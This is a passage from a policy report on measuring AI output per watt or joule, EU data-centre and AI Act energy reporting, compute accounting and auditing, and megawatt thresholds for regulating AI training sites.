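The study covered more than 20 small models, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token, mostly from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families. The hardware ranged from Apple's M4 Max, a desktop chip, to data-centre chips from Nvidia, AMD and SambaNova. The queries were 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and 38,500 multiple-choice exam questions. A chat answer counted as correct if a judging model rated it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. The power figures come from software readings, cover only the AI chip and can be wrong by 10 to 15 per cent.

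The best single small model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.3 per cent of the queries successfully. The paper's headline figure of 88.7 per cent counts a query as answered if any of the small models got it right, so a system could reach that figure only by always choosing in advance a model that would answer correctly whenever there was one.

The next table shows the best small model and a leading local chip for each year. The last column is the power, calculated by dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt.

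| Year | Model and chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B, Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B, Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

The score rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to the models and 1.7 to the hardware. The table shows that the first factor comes from a tripling of accuracy and the second from a fall in power of about 40 per cent. Speed does not affect the score.

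The gain measured per joule was 18-fold, in only 16 months and over a different set of chips. The models account for about the same factor as before, but the hardware factor is 5.9 because newer chips also finish sooner.

The same difference appears between desktop and data-centre hardware. Running the same models one query at a time, Nvidia's B200 achieved 1.4 times the M4 Max's score per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times its score per joule.

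### Where watts and joules disagree

Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that systems rank in the same order whichever of the paper's scores is used. Some of their results contradict this. They ran MiniMax-M2.5 on 80 command-line tasks, on both a server with eight H100s and an M4 Max.

| | Eight H100s | M4 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 39.7% | 37.5% |
| Power | 1,151 W | 295 W |
| Energy per attempt | 2,300 joules | 6,580 joules |
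| Accuracy per watt | 0.00035 | **0.00127** |
| Accuracy per joule | **0.000173** | 0.000057 |

The Apple machine scores 3.7 times higher per watt but 3 times lower per joule, because it takes eleven times as long. The electricity bill depends on joules, but a designer who has to keep a phone from overheating needs to limit watts.

The per-watt score is an even worse measure when a chip serves many users at once. Doing so is one of the best ways available to save energy, but it would lower an operator's score. When a B200 running Qwen3-8B went from one query at a time to 64, the energy per query fell from 6,449 joules to 548, while the chip's power rose from 255 to 883 watts. Accuracy per joule therefore improved nearly twelvefold, but accuracy per watt, by the formula, would fall by a factor of about 3.5.

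Accuracy per watt falls as an operator adds machines, because accuracy is a percentage and does not grow with the amount of work. Adding a second identical machine doubles the power but leaves accuracy the same, so accuracy per watt halves. Accuracy per joule avoids this problem because it uses the energy of one query, which makes it the better of the two for regulation.

Score per joule has its own weakness: a model that fails most tasks can beat a more accurate one if it uses much less energy. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 solved 16.4 per cent at 7,310 joules per attempt on the eight H100s. Qwen3-235B solved only 5.5 per cent but used 1,180 joules per attempt, so it scored about twice as high per joule.

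Lower precision has a similar effect. When Qwen3-14B went from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, its accuracy on graduate-level exam questions fell from 54.5 to 49 per cent and its energy use fell by a factor of 3.2. Accuracy per joule almost tripled even though accuracy fell. That loss of accuracy may be acceptable in a chatbot but not in a medical system. A rule would need to set a minimum accuracy and compare energy use only among the systems that reach it.

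### Intelligence per unit of energy

More ambitious proposals try to cover intelligence in general. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as its weighted score on a list of tasks, and then divides its power by that score:

$$I = \sum_i w_i P_i \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\text{power}}{I}$$

$P_i$ is performance on task $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the task's difficulty. A lower $\Phi$ is better. Suppose a 500-watt system scores 0.9 on an easy task with weight 1 and 0.4 on a hard one with weight 4. Its intelligence is 2.5, so its $\Phi$ is 200 watts per unit. If the hard task had a weight of 2 instead, $\Phi$ would be 294. These weights depend on judgement as much as those in the composite hardware units did.

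Perrier goes on to derive a physical minimum for $\Phi$ from Landauer's limit:

$$\Phi \geq \frac{k_B T \ln 2 \times F}{\alpha \tau}$$

$F$ is the factor by which the hardware exceeds Landauer's minimum, $\tau$ is the time allowed, and $\alpha$ is the most intelligence that one irreversible operation, such as erasing a bit, can contribute. Perrier assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, because planning means considering and discarding alternatives, which erases information. He concedes that it is unclear how widely this assumption holds. The paper contains no measurements, and nobody can use the formula in a report without a value for $\alpha$.

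*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) measures learning and control separately, each in bits per joule, instead of using a single score. Both measures use mutual information, as compute-channel capacity does.

For learning, they count the new information about the environment that a system retains:

$$\eta_{\text{learning}} = \frac{I(W_{\text{after}}; Z \mid W_{\text{before}})}{E}$$

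$W$ is the system's internal state, $Z$ is whatever there is to learn about the environment, and $E$ is the energy used. If the environment contains a hidden 8-bit code and the system learns 6 of its bits using 3 joules, it scores 2 bits per joule.

They measure control by the largest amount of information that a system's actions can convey to its later observations, per joule used to act. A robot arm that can reliably put an object in any of eight places has 3 bits of control. If each movement uses 30 joules, the arm achieves 0.1 bits per joule.

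Takahashi and Hayashi say that such numbers are relative to a benchmark. Somebody has to choose $Z$, and in the real world there is no single correct list of things to learn. The numbers also depend on how finely the sensors distinguish outcomes. A camera that could distinguish eighty positions might give the same arm twice as many bits.

Bits per joule also depends on where the measurement boundary is drawn. In principle, a system can copy information into blank memory while releasing almost no heat, provided it works slowly enough. But blanking the memory beforehand takes energy. If an operator leaves that energy outside the boundary, the measured bits per joule can be arbitrarily high.

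Nobody can write down $Z$ for a language model, so Takahashi and Hayashi suggest measuring how well the model compresses text. They compare two models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The larger model encodes a test text in 2.98 bits per token, compared with 3.44 for the smaller, which saves about $4.5 \times 10^8$ bits over a billion tokens. They estimate that training the larger model took $4.4 \times 10^9$ joules more (about 1,200 kilowatt-hours), so each extra joule saved about 0.1 bits over those billion tokens.

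The billion tokens were an arbitrary choice. With ten billion, the same two models trained with the same energy would score 1 bit per joule. The calculation can still compare two ways of training if everyone uses the same text, but a law couldn't use the resulting figure on its own.

### Problems for regulation

A fixed test becomes less useful as models improve, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B already scores 71.3 per cent on the queries in *Intelligence per Watt*, so better answers alone can raise its accuracy-per-watt score by a factor of at most 1.4. A regulator would have to introduce harder questions, and every system's score would drop when it did.

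Developers can also train for the test. Litowitz and colleagues connect the problem of measuring AI output with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. Keeping the test questions secret would help, but then outsiders could not check the score.

The choice of test can reverse a ranking. On the chat prompts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.2 per cent and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 scored 81.9. On the reasoning questions, GPT-5 scored 82.9 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B about 65.

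The same hardware also scores differently with each model. An M4 Max reached 0.0014 per watt with Qwen3-4B and 0.0042 with GPT-OSS-120B, and an export official who wants to rate the chip has no reason to prefer either figure. Algorithmic progress would also raise the score of unchanged hardware. The score can't be measured during a training run, because there is no finished model to test.

The most serious objection is that efficiency does not measure danger. A model that could help someone make a weapon might use a lot of energy for each answer and score very badly, while a harmless chatbot on a phone scored well. Developers could comply with a maximum for intelligence per joule by wasting electricity, and a minimum would push them to make capable models that need less energy to run. The systems with the best scores may also be the hardest to supervise. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that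 an iPhone 16 Pro scored about seven times as high per watt as desktop hardware running the same model. (The accuracy and power they report for the phone imply a gap about three times larger.) They also note that misuse may be harder to detect when people run models on their own devices, because no cloud provider is there to enforce a usage policy.

As with more efficient chips, operators can use the energy saved on each task to run more tasks. The Green Software Foundation accepts this point in its note and says that absolute reductions still matter.

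Defenders of output measures can reply that every other unit counts something nobody wants for its own sake. Users pay for correct answers, and a public authority deciding whether a data centre deserves scarce grid capacity may reasonably ask what the electricity will achieve. A system that solves a problem can have the same FLOP count as one that makes no progress. Capability is also more closely related to risk than the amount of computing is, as supporters of compute thresholds admit.

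This argument for measuring output works well in energy policy, where both the benefit and the energy matter, but less well for dangerous capabilities. A regulator worried about those should test for them directly and not divide the result by joules, which would hide how capable the model is.

### A ratio or a unit?

None of these scores is a unit of compute. Like PUE, they are ratios and don't add up across sites.

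Multiplying correct answers per joule by the energy used gives a number of correct answers, which a company could add up across its sites as long as all of them used the same test. The 100-megawatt site used 240 GWh in 100 days. If the energy figures in the invented example cover the whole site, it could produce about 1.7 trillion correct answers with the concise model and about 0.7 trillion with the verbose one.

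But the total more than halves when the operator runs a different model on the same chips at the same power. Because it measures output, an inspector who wants to know how much computing the site did still needs the FLOP or the kilowatt-hours. Energy per correct answer should be reported beside that figure, along with the test, the minimum accuracy and the measurement boundary.

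## How would operators report, and who could check?

An inspector can use FLOP and kilowatt-hours only if somebody has recorded them. The EU already requires operators of large data centres to report their energy use and developers of general-purpose AI models to document how much energy their models use, but nothing links the two sets of records.

### What European data centres report

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive created a reporting duty for data centres in 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) lists the figures that operators must send to a European database. It covers every data centre whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined rated power of at least 500 kilowatts. Operators file a separate report for each location by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar year.

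The two fields that matter most for counting compute are the total energy entering the site, including fuel, and the energy that reaches the computing equipment. Operators normally read the second at the battery system that protects the servers from power cuts. The first divided by the second is the power usage effectiveness (PUE).

The regulation also has a rule for cogeneration plants, which produce electricity and heat together. If the plant is inside the site's boundary, the operator counts the fuel it burns. If it is outside, the operator counts the electricity and heat the plant supplies. The same servers could therefore have a much higher energy total if the plant is inside the boundary.

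Operators also report the heat they supply to outside users, but they don't subtract it from their total energy, so selling heat cannot reduce a site's reported consumption. They also report the average temperature of the fluid that carries heat out of the computer room. These two figures are nearly enough for an exergy calculation, but operators measure them in different places. If a heat pump raises the heat from 40°C to 80°C before delivery, the reported temperature gives an exergy factor of 0.06, while the delivered heat has a factor of 0.17.

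The regulation contains a quality-adjusted measure of hardware. Operators report the sum of their servers' scores on SERT, a benchmark of server performance, at least for servers installed since the regulation took effect. One permitted source for these scores is a table of CPU models, which doesn't count the GPUs in an AI server. This measure is a precedent for putting a common hardware unit into law, but it is of little use for AI.

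### What the public sees

The database shows only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The Commission and national governments must keep each site's figures confidential. Only about 770 sites, roughly 36 per cent of those eligible, took part in the first round, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*.

The European Commission weights each site's PUE by its total energy when it calculates a country's average, so dividing the country's total energy by that average can underestimate the energy delivered to equipment. Suppose a country has two sites that each use 100 GWh, with PUEs of 1.2 and 2.0. The published average would be 1.6, which gives an estimate of 125 GWh. The sites would deliver 133 GWh to their equipment, for a combined PUE of 1.5, so the estimate would be about 6 per cent too low.

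In September 2026 the European Commission approved a second regulation, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). Unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months, the database will issue a public label for each reporting site by 15 August 2027. Mondaq's *Data Centres* lists the indicators, which include PUE, water use, heat reuse and the shares of renewable and low-emission energy. But the scheme does not provide for publishing a site's total electricity use, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026).

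Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the draft label for leaving out the efficiency of the computing equipment. The criticism is fair. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) calculated that cutting a site's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 would reduce its electricity use by 25 per cent. Replacing Huawei's CloudMatrix systems with Nvidia's GB200s would cut energy per operation by about 60 per cent but might not change the site's PUE.

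### The energy behind a model

The AI Act requires reporting on models instead of buildings. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act's rules on energy are patchy. Developers of general-purpose models must document the compute used for training and the model's energy consumption. For "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, the Act requires only training compute. Neither rule mentions inference. A code of practice that most large AI companies have signed adds inference compute, but a company can leave the code at any time and show compliance in another way.

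Only authorities bound by confidentiality can see these documents. If developers don't know how much energy they used, the Act lets them estimate it from the computing resources they used. This estimate cannot be used to check the operation count, because both come from the same data.

Ebert and colleagues surveyed eleven jurisdictions and found binding rules on the energy use of AI models only in the EU. Elsewhere, any rules on energy use apply to data centres. Japan requires large energy users, including data centres, to report their consumption and has set a PUE target of 1.4 for 2030. China has mandatory efficiency standards but no public reporting. The US federal government requires neither efficiency standards nor public reporting, and California's training data transparency law does not require disclosure of energy use or compute.

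Energy data for a whole site cannot replace data on the models it runs, because two sites could report the same electricity use and PUE even if one runs a simple search service for millions of people and the other runs a reasoning model for far fewer. Ebert and colleagues cite benchmark results in which reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, used on average 30 times as much energy as models without that ability.

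The EU collects data on both data centres and AI models but can't match the two, because the data-centre database has no field for AI work and the model documentation has no field for the site. Many models sold in Europe were also trained outside it, at sites that never report to the database. Ebert and colleagues want developers to publish each AI system's yearly energy use, the number of queries it answered, the spread of energy per query and the regions where the computing took place. Knowing the regions would at least narrow down which data centres to compare with which models.

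### Dividing a shared site

When a developer rents computing power, three companies may each hold part of the record. The building's owner reads the electricity meter. The cloud company knows which chips the developer rented and for how long. The developer knows the model, the training data and the number format.

This division makes reports harder to compile, and EU rules allow for this at colocation sites, where customers install their own servers. In the first two reporting rounds, operators there could report server and storage capacity for only part of their floor area, and they may still collect data from customers anonymously. But the division also makes reports harder to falsify, because no single company controls all the fields. A company that owns the building, the chips and the model could much more easily make its figures agree.

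Someone also has to decide who is responsible for the energy used by idle chips and cooling. Suppose two customers each rent 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers for 100 days. One trains models the whole time, and the other leaves its servers idle half the time. Assume that each server draws 7.92 kilowatts in training and 1.86 when idle, as Latif and colleagues measured, and that the PUE is 1.25. There are three ways to count the customers' energy.

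| Method | Busy customer | Half-idle customer | Not assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| By metered energy, including idle time | 23.8 GWh | 14.7 GWh | 0 |
| By rented capacity | 19.2 GWh | 19.2 GWh | 0 |
| Only while jobs run | 23.8 GWh | 11.9 GWh | 2.8 GWh |

The first method is the best for an energy ledger because the customers' figures add up to the site's meter reading and each customer is accountable for the electricity its own servers used. The second assigns too little electricity to the busy customer, though it would suit a rule about who holds scarce capacity. The third leaves some electricity unassigned, so an auditor could not reconcile the customers' reports with the meter.

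### What belongs to a model

Besides the final training run, developers usually run experiments, abandon failed attempts, generate data with other models and fine-tune the trained model. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that the final training run took 5.7 per cent of OpenAI's compute budget in 2024, while research and development took 64.5 per cent. A rule that covers only final runs would therefore miss most of a developer's computing.

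Besides discarded runs, Casper and colleagues would count steps that were unnecessary in theory and steps outside the training itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended counting only end-to-end training, excluding recomputation and discarded branches. Casper and colleagues argue that this would let developers move much of their work into the exempt categories.

They allow two exemptions. A developer need not count the computing behind models and data that others have released openly, because it often can't find out how much was used, and anyone else could start from the same material. To prevent abuse, a regulator could still count the computing behind anything the developer itself released in the six months before the project began. The other exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from training data. Without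 this exemption, a developer near a threshold would have a reason to skip safety tests. The developer must show that the work did not also make the model more capable, but whether it did is often debatable.

Developers may also estimate what they can't measure, as long as they explain how in their itemised report. Regulators should review thresholds and accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

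Casper and colleagues wrote these principles for deciding whether a model crosses a threshold. An energy ledger needs different rules, because its entries have to sum to the total energy used. Suppose a company uses 50 GWh to train a large model and then uses that model to teach two smaller ones, which take 10 GWh each. If the large model's training is included, each smaller model took 60 GWh. Those two figures sum to 120 GWh, but the company's meters recorded only 70. A regulator who wants to know both the energy that went into each model and the energy the company used has to record them separately.

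| Item | Operator's energy for the year | Computing behind one model |
|---|---|---|
| Failed and discarded runs | count | count |
| Synthetic data | count if the operator's own chips generated it | count |
| Larger model used as a teacher | count once, when trained | count for every model it taught |
| Open model from another developer | leave out | leave out |
| Work that only reduces risk | count | may leave out, with reasons |
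| Idle chips and cooling | count | no operations to count |

*The last column follows Casper and colleagues, except for the last row.*

The safety exemption does not belong in the energy column, because power stations have to supply the electricity whatever it is used for. EU rules differ from the last column in places. For example, they let developers leave out the training of a teacher model.

### A sample report

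The next table is a completed report for a fictional 100-megawatt site and one training run done there during the year. The site has 7,125 servers with eight H100s each.

| Field | Whole site, one year | One training run |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 8,760 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Energy entering the site | 560 GWh | 141 GWh (share) |
| Energy reaching the equipment | 448 GWh | 113 GWh |
| Chips | 57,000 H100s | 50,000 H100s |
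| Chip-hours | 499 million installed | 100 million used |
| Equipment power per chip | 0.90 kW | 1.13 kW |
| Number format | mixed | 16 bits |
| Utilisation | not recorded | 40% |
| Operations, calculated from the chips | not recorded | $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Operations, calculated from the model | not applicable | $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ |

*The model has 3 trillion parameters, uses 600 billion of them for each token and trained on 40 trillion tokens.*

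The two operation counts come from the two methods in the European Commission's guidelines. Dividing the equipment's energy by the chip-hours gives the power per chip, which should be near 1.1 kilowatts for an H100 in training.

An error in one field usually produces an odd value in another.

| Mistake | Reported figure | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Using the chip's sparse peak rate | $2.9 \times 10^{26}$ operations from the chips | twice the count from the model |
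| Using all parameters instead of the active ones | $7.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations from the model | would need a utilisation of about 200% |
| Leaving out half the chip-hours | 50 million chip-hours | 2.3 kW per chip, well above the rated power |
| Reporting only the chips' own energy | 60 GWh for the equipment | 0.6 kW per chip, too little for a busy server |

The operation count from the chips can differ from the count from the model even when an operator reports honestly. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, so the count from the chips can be up to a third higher. Operators should therefore state on the form whether their utilisation figure includes recomputation.

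Deliberate errors are harder to catch. To get below $10^{26}$, this developer could report a utilisation of 20 per cent, which would reduce the count from the chips to $7.1 \times 10^{25}$. The reported energy and chip-hours would still be true, and the power per chip would look normal. The developer would also have to report half the true number of parameters or tokens to make the other count agree. A utilisation of 20 per cent is at the bottom of the usual range, so it might attract an auditor's attention, but the auditor would need the training logs to prove it false.

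### What an outsider can establish

Utility meters provide the strongest evidence, because a power company reads them for its own billing. A meter reading is far more accurate than any factor used to convert it into operations. It sets an upper limit on how many operations a site's hardware can have performed. On H100s, $10^{26}$ operations take at least about 31 GWh under the most favourable assumptions used earlier, so an H100 site that used 20 GWh in a year cannot have performed that many operations that year.

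Above that level, the meter reading is much less conclusive. The site in the sample report used 560 GWh, which could have powered five such runs at the 99 GWh calculated earlier from measured power, or a full year of answering users' requests. Readings taken every few minutes might help distinguish the two, since requests rise and fall with the time of day while a long training run draws fairly steady power. But an operator can hide that variation by running other jobs in quiet hours, and the pattern would still not identify a model.

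Grid-connection records show a site's capacity, often before it opens. AI data centres draw on average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, so a 100-megawatt connection suggests yearly use of about 530 to 700 GWh. The records don't cover on-site generators, such as xAI's gas turbines, so an inspector also needs fuel purchase records or a meter on the generators.

Satellite images are useful where an owner or a government won't cooperate. By Epoch AI's own assessment, its power estimates from such images are usually within a factor of 1.4, so an estimate of 100 megawatts means roughly 70 to 140. That is accurate enough to find a large undeclared site but not to check a declared figure.

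Thermal images can add evidence that a site is running. A satellite records the servers' heat only at the moment it passes over, and weather and the type of cooling affect how warm the equipment looks. Epoch AI's error range comes from counting fans and cooling units, so it doesn't apply to estimates based on heat. Neither method would work well on a site hidden underground or inside a factory.

Chip inventories show the type of hardware, which is the largest gap in the energy data. Manufacturers know what they sold and to whom, and an inspector can compare their records with the installed machines. But an inventory doesn't show how much the chips are used. Epoch AI estimates that about a fifth of the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running. Buyers can also resell or smuggle chips.

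Inventories and meters work better together, but operators could still cheat. In Latif and colleagues' stress test, a server drew 8.48 kilowatts. At that rate, plus 14 per cent for the rest of the cluster, the sample site's 57,000 chips could use at most about 600 GWh in a year. A higher reading on the equipment's meter would reveal undeclared machines. But the declared chips used only 448 GWh, so the operator could run about 16,000 undeclared H100s all year without the total exceeding 600 GWh.

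Only an audit inside the company can show which job ran. An auditor can compare the developer's training logs with the cloud company's scheduling records and invoices, and check both against the meter readings. EU operators must already keep a record of their measuring points and devices for at least ten years, which helps an auditor confirm that the meter covered the right equipment. The auditor should also check whether the power figures come from meters or from less accurate software readings. Audits cost more than the other checks and depend on honest logs, so it makes sense to use the cheaper checks to choose which sites to audit. China's inspectors likewise visit only a sample of machine rooms.

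### Commercial secrecy

The reporting duties have already caused trouble over confidentiality, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. Under the EU's directive, operators must publish their data except for trade secrets, but the delegated regulation treats every site's submission as commercially confidential.

Ebert and colleagues argue that trade secrecy should not prevent the publication of inference energy and computing locations. They write that a competitor could not work out a model's design from its energy use, because too many unknown factors affect that use. These include the model's size, the number format, how the company groups requests and how well the building cools its servers.

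That argument is persuasive for a yearly total but not for the sample report, which is meant to let a reader connect energy with hardware and operations. A competitor who saw the report would learn the model's size, the amount of training data and how efficiently the developer uses its chips. The fields that reveal these details should go to a regulator or auditor under confidentiality rules, while the public could see the site's yearly energy and the type of hardware.

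Operators have less reason to keep a very large site's yearly energy use secret, because the power company already knows it and analysts can estimate the site's power from satellite images. Secrecy mostly keeps the exact figure from nearby residents and researchers. Military sites are different, and the EU does not require data centres that serve only defence and civil protection to report these data.

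### Small operators

The EU's 500-kilowatt minimum exempts small operators without missing much AI training. At 1.45 kilowatts per chip, 500 kilowatts can power about 340 H100s. Running for a year at 16 bits and 40 per cent utilisation, they would complete about $4.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than half the AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$. GB200 systems with the same total power would complete about $8 \times 10^{24}$, so a site just below the minimum could pass the threshold with the next generation of chips. A developer could also split a run among several small sites, since the minimum applies to each site separately.

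Most of the energy fields take little work to report because operators already pay for the electricity and read the meters. Data held by customers is harder to report. In its March draft, the European Commission proposed dropping the fields on data traffic, partly because some operators had difficulty supplying them. Sites below 500 kilowatts and sites still under construction will be able to report voluntarily and receive a label. Those under construction can submit the figures they expect to achieve.

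The industry association DIGITALEUROPE accepts a gradual approach, but its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) calls it premature to set minimum performance standards. The Commission is consulting on such standards until 14 December 2026. The association's view is not neutral, since its members would have to meet the standards, but the poor response in the first reporting round gives that view some support. Data from a third of eligible sites may not represent the rest, particularly if the best-run sites were the most likely to report.

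The full sample report would be excessive for a company with a few dozen servers, which could report just its yearly energy and an inventory of its chips. Only developers whose training runs come near a legal threshold would also report utilisation and operations. They have to estimate their operations anyway, and they know the number of chips and hours from their own schedules or cloud bills. Their only new work would be to get the matching energy figure from whoever reads the meter.

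## What would thresholds and caps in energy units do?

Some US states have rules that apply only above a set number of megawatts, because power lines and power stations have to supply those megawatts. Apparently no government has set a threshold for AI itself in megawatts or kilowatt-hours, but the likely effects of one can still be calculated from the power that existing chips use.

### Megawatt thresholds in law

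The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in 2025, requires the state's utility commission to set connection standards for customers whose total load at a single site would exceed 75 megawatts. The commission may lower that threshold but not raise it. The standards are meant to support business, keep the grid reliable and avoid spending on power lines that go unused. A customer must pay at least \$100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in Texas. In an energy emergency, the grid operator can require large customers with backup generators to run them or cut consumption. The definition of a large customer doesn't mention computing, so it also covers facilities such as steelworks.

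The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026) sets its threshold at 50 megawatts, measured as the highest average load expected over any 15 minutes in a month. Utilities must charge customers of that size the full cost of serving them. Such a data centre can't get a water permit without a hearing, and may have to use reclaimed water. The act also bars utilities from knowingly supplying these customers if they are based in, or controlled by, a "foreign country of concern", regardless of which models run at the site.

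Other states have chosen different thresholds. *Data center site selection strategy update* (Prisco, 2026) reports that Oregon sets a separate electricity rate for customers at 20 megawatts or more, Virginia requires those at 25 megawatts or more to pay for new generation, and Alabama tests whether contracts of 150 megawatts or more benefit other customers.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, wants to register large computing loads as a separate class. Its April draft set the threshold at 20 megawatts (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers*, 2026). In August, NERC split the class into owners and operators and raised the threshold to 50 megawatts (NERC, 2026; Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*, 2026). The October version covered computing loads of at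 least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC sent its proposal to federal regulators in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026), and nothing suggests that the class is in force yet.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had ordered NERC to act and set a deadline of 31 December for the new standards (FERC, 2026). Its chairman said that data centres and cryptocurrency mines can change their demand almost instantly, which makes the grid's voltage unstable (quoted in POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026).

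PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., proposed cutting power to new 50-megawatt sites before other customers during shortages, unless the sites had secured their own supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers*. FERC rejected that part of the plan but allowed a register of large sites, due to open on 12 October 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

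| Rule | Threshold | H100s such a site could run | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 20 MW | 11,400 | separate electricity rate |
| Virginia | 25 MW | 14,300 | paying for new generation |
| Florida | 50 MW | 28,600 | electricity costs and water |
| NERC class (proposed) | 50 MW | 28,600 | grid stability |
| PJM register | 50 MW | 28,600 | grid planning |
| Texas | 75 MW | 42,900 | grid reliability and costs |
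| Alabama | 150 MW | 85,700 | protecting other customers |

*At 1.4 kilowatts per chip and a PUE of 1.25, or 1.75 kilowatts of site power per chip.*

These rules cover many of the sites that could train a dangerous model, although nobody wrote them for that purpose. A 50-megawatt site full of H100s could perform $10^{26}$ operations in 102 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The thresholds are likely to keep differing across the country. Six regional grid operators have proposed rules with size thresholds, but according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), no single national approach is emerging.

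### A cluster limit in megawatts

The revoked American executive order required companies to report clusters that could perform more than $10^{20}$ operations per second. About 101,000 H100s reach that speed at 16-bit precision. A cluster of that size needs 141 megawatts for the computing equipment and 177 megawatts for the whole site, so a regulator could try replacing the old reporting threshold with one of 177 megawatts.

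The two limits match only for H100s.

| Hardware | Site power for $10^{20}$ FLOP/s | Speed allowed by a 177 MW limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 115 MW | $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 177 MW | $1.0 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 285 MW | $0.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s |

*Peak rates at 16 bits. The GB200 and CloudMatrix figures add 14 per cent for the rest of the cluster.*

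The match also gets worse over time. If computing per watt keeps growing by a factor of 1.34 a year, as it has in leading AI supercomputers, a cluster with the same computing capacity will need less power each year.

| Years from the start | Site power for $10^{20}$ FLOP/s | Speed allowed by a 177 MW limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 177 MW | $1.0 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s |
| 1 | 132 MW | $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s |
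| 3 | 74 MW | $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s |
| 5 | 41 MW | $4.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s |

The five-year figure ranges from 30 to 58 megawatts across the trend's confidence interval. The cluster would fall below the Texas threshold after about three years. Some of this drift has already happened, because the H100 dates from 2022 and a GB200 cluster needs only 115 megawatts.

### When drift is a fault

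Drift is not a problem for a rule that protects the grid, because a line that can carry 177 megawatts can carry them whichever chips use the power. If operators get more computing from the same load, that is a benefit. A cap on physical load should therefore stay fixed until the grid changes.

If the threshold is supposed to mark a fixed level of capability, drift is a fault, and better algorithms make it worse. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Combined with improvements in chip efficiency, this means the energy needed falls about fourfold a year.

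| Over five years, for a fixed capability | Fall in what a run needs |
|---|---|
| Operations | about 240-fold |
| Energy | about 1,050-fold |

These estimates extrapolate uncertain trends and are unlikely to hold exactly for five years. Better chips make an energy threshold drift about four times further than a FLOP threshold over that period, but most of the drift comes from better algorithms and affects both, which weakens the case against energy.

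A limit meant to cover only the few largest developers would have to rise, because the power that leading AI systems need has doubled every year.

### Sixteen chips

Article II of the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, would require any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to move into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about 28 kilowatts, including cooling. Florida's threshold is about 1,800 times higher, and the 500 kilowatts at which European data centres have to report is about 18 times higher.

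The limit is so low because of the treaty's limits on training. MIRI's example agreement, which uses the same cluster size, would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Sixteen H100s working at 8 bits and 50 per cent utilisation would reach $10^{22}$ operations in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach $10^{24}$. The two-year run would use about 0.5 GWh, which an office building or small factory could use without attracting attention.

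*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also estimates how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes. Converting those sizes into power shows where a megawatt rule stops being useful.

| Cluster size | Site power | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 175 MW | hard to hide |
| 10,000 H100s | 17.5 MW | intelligence services could probably locate it |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.75 MW | unclear |
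| Under 100 H100s | under 175 kW | may be quite difficult |

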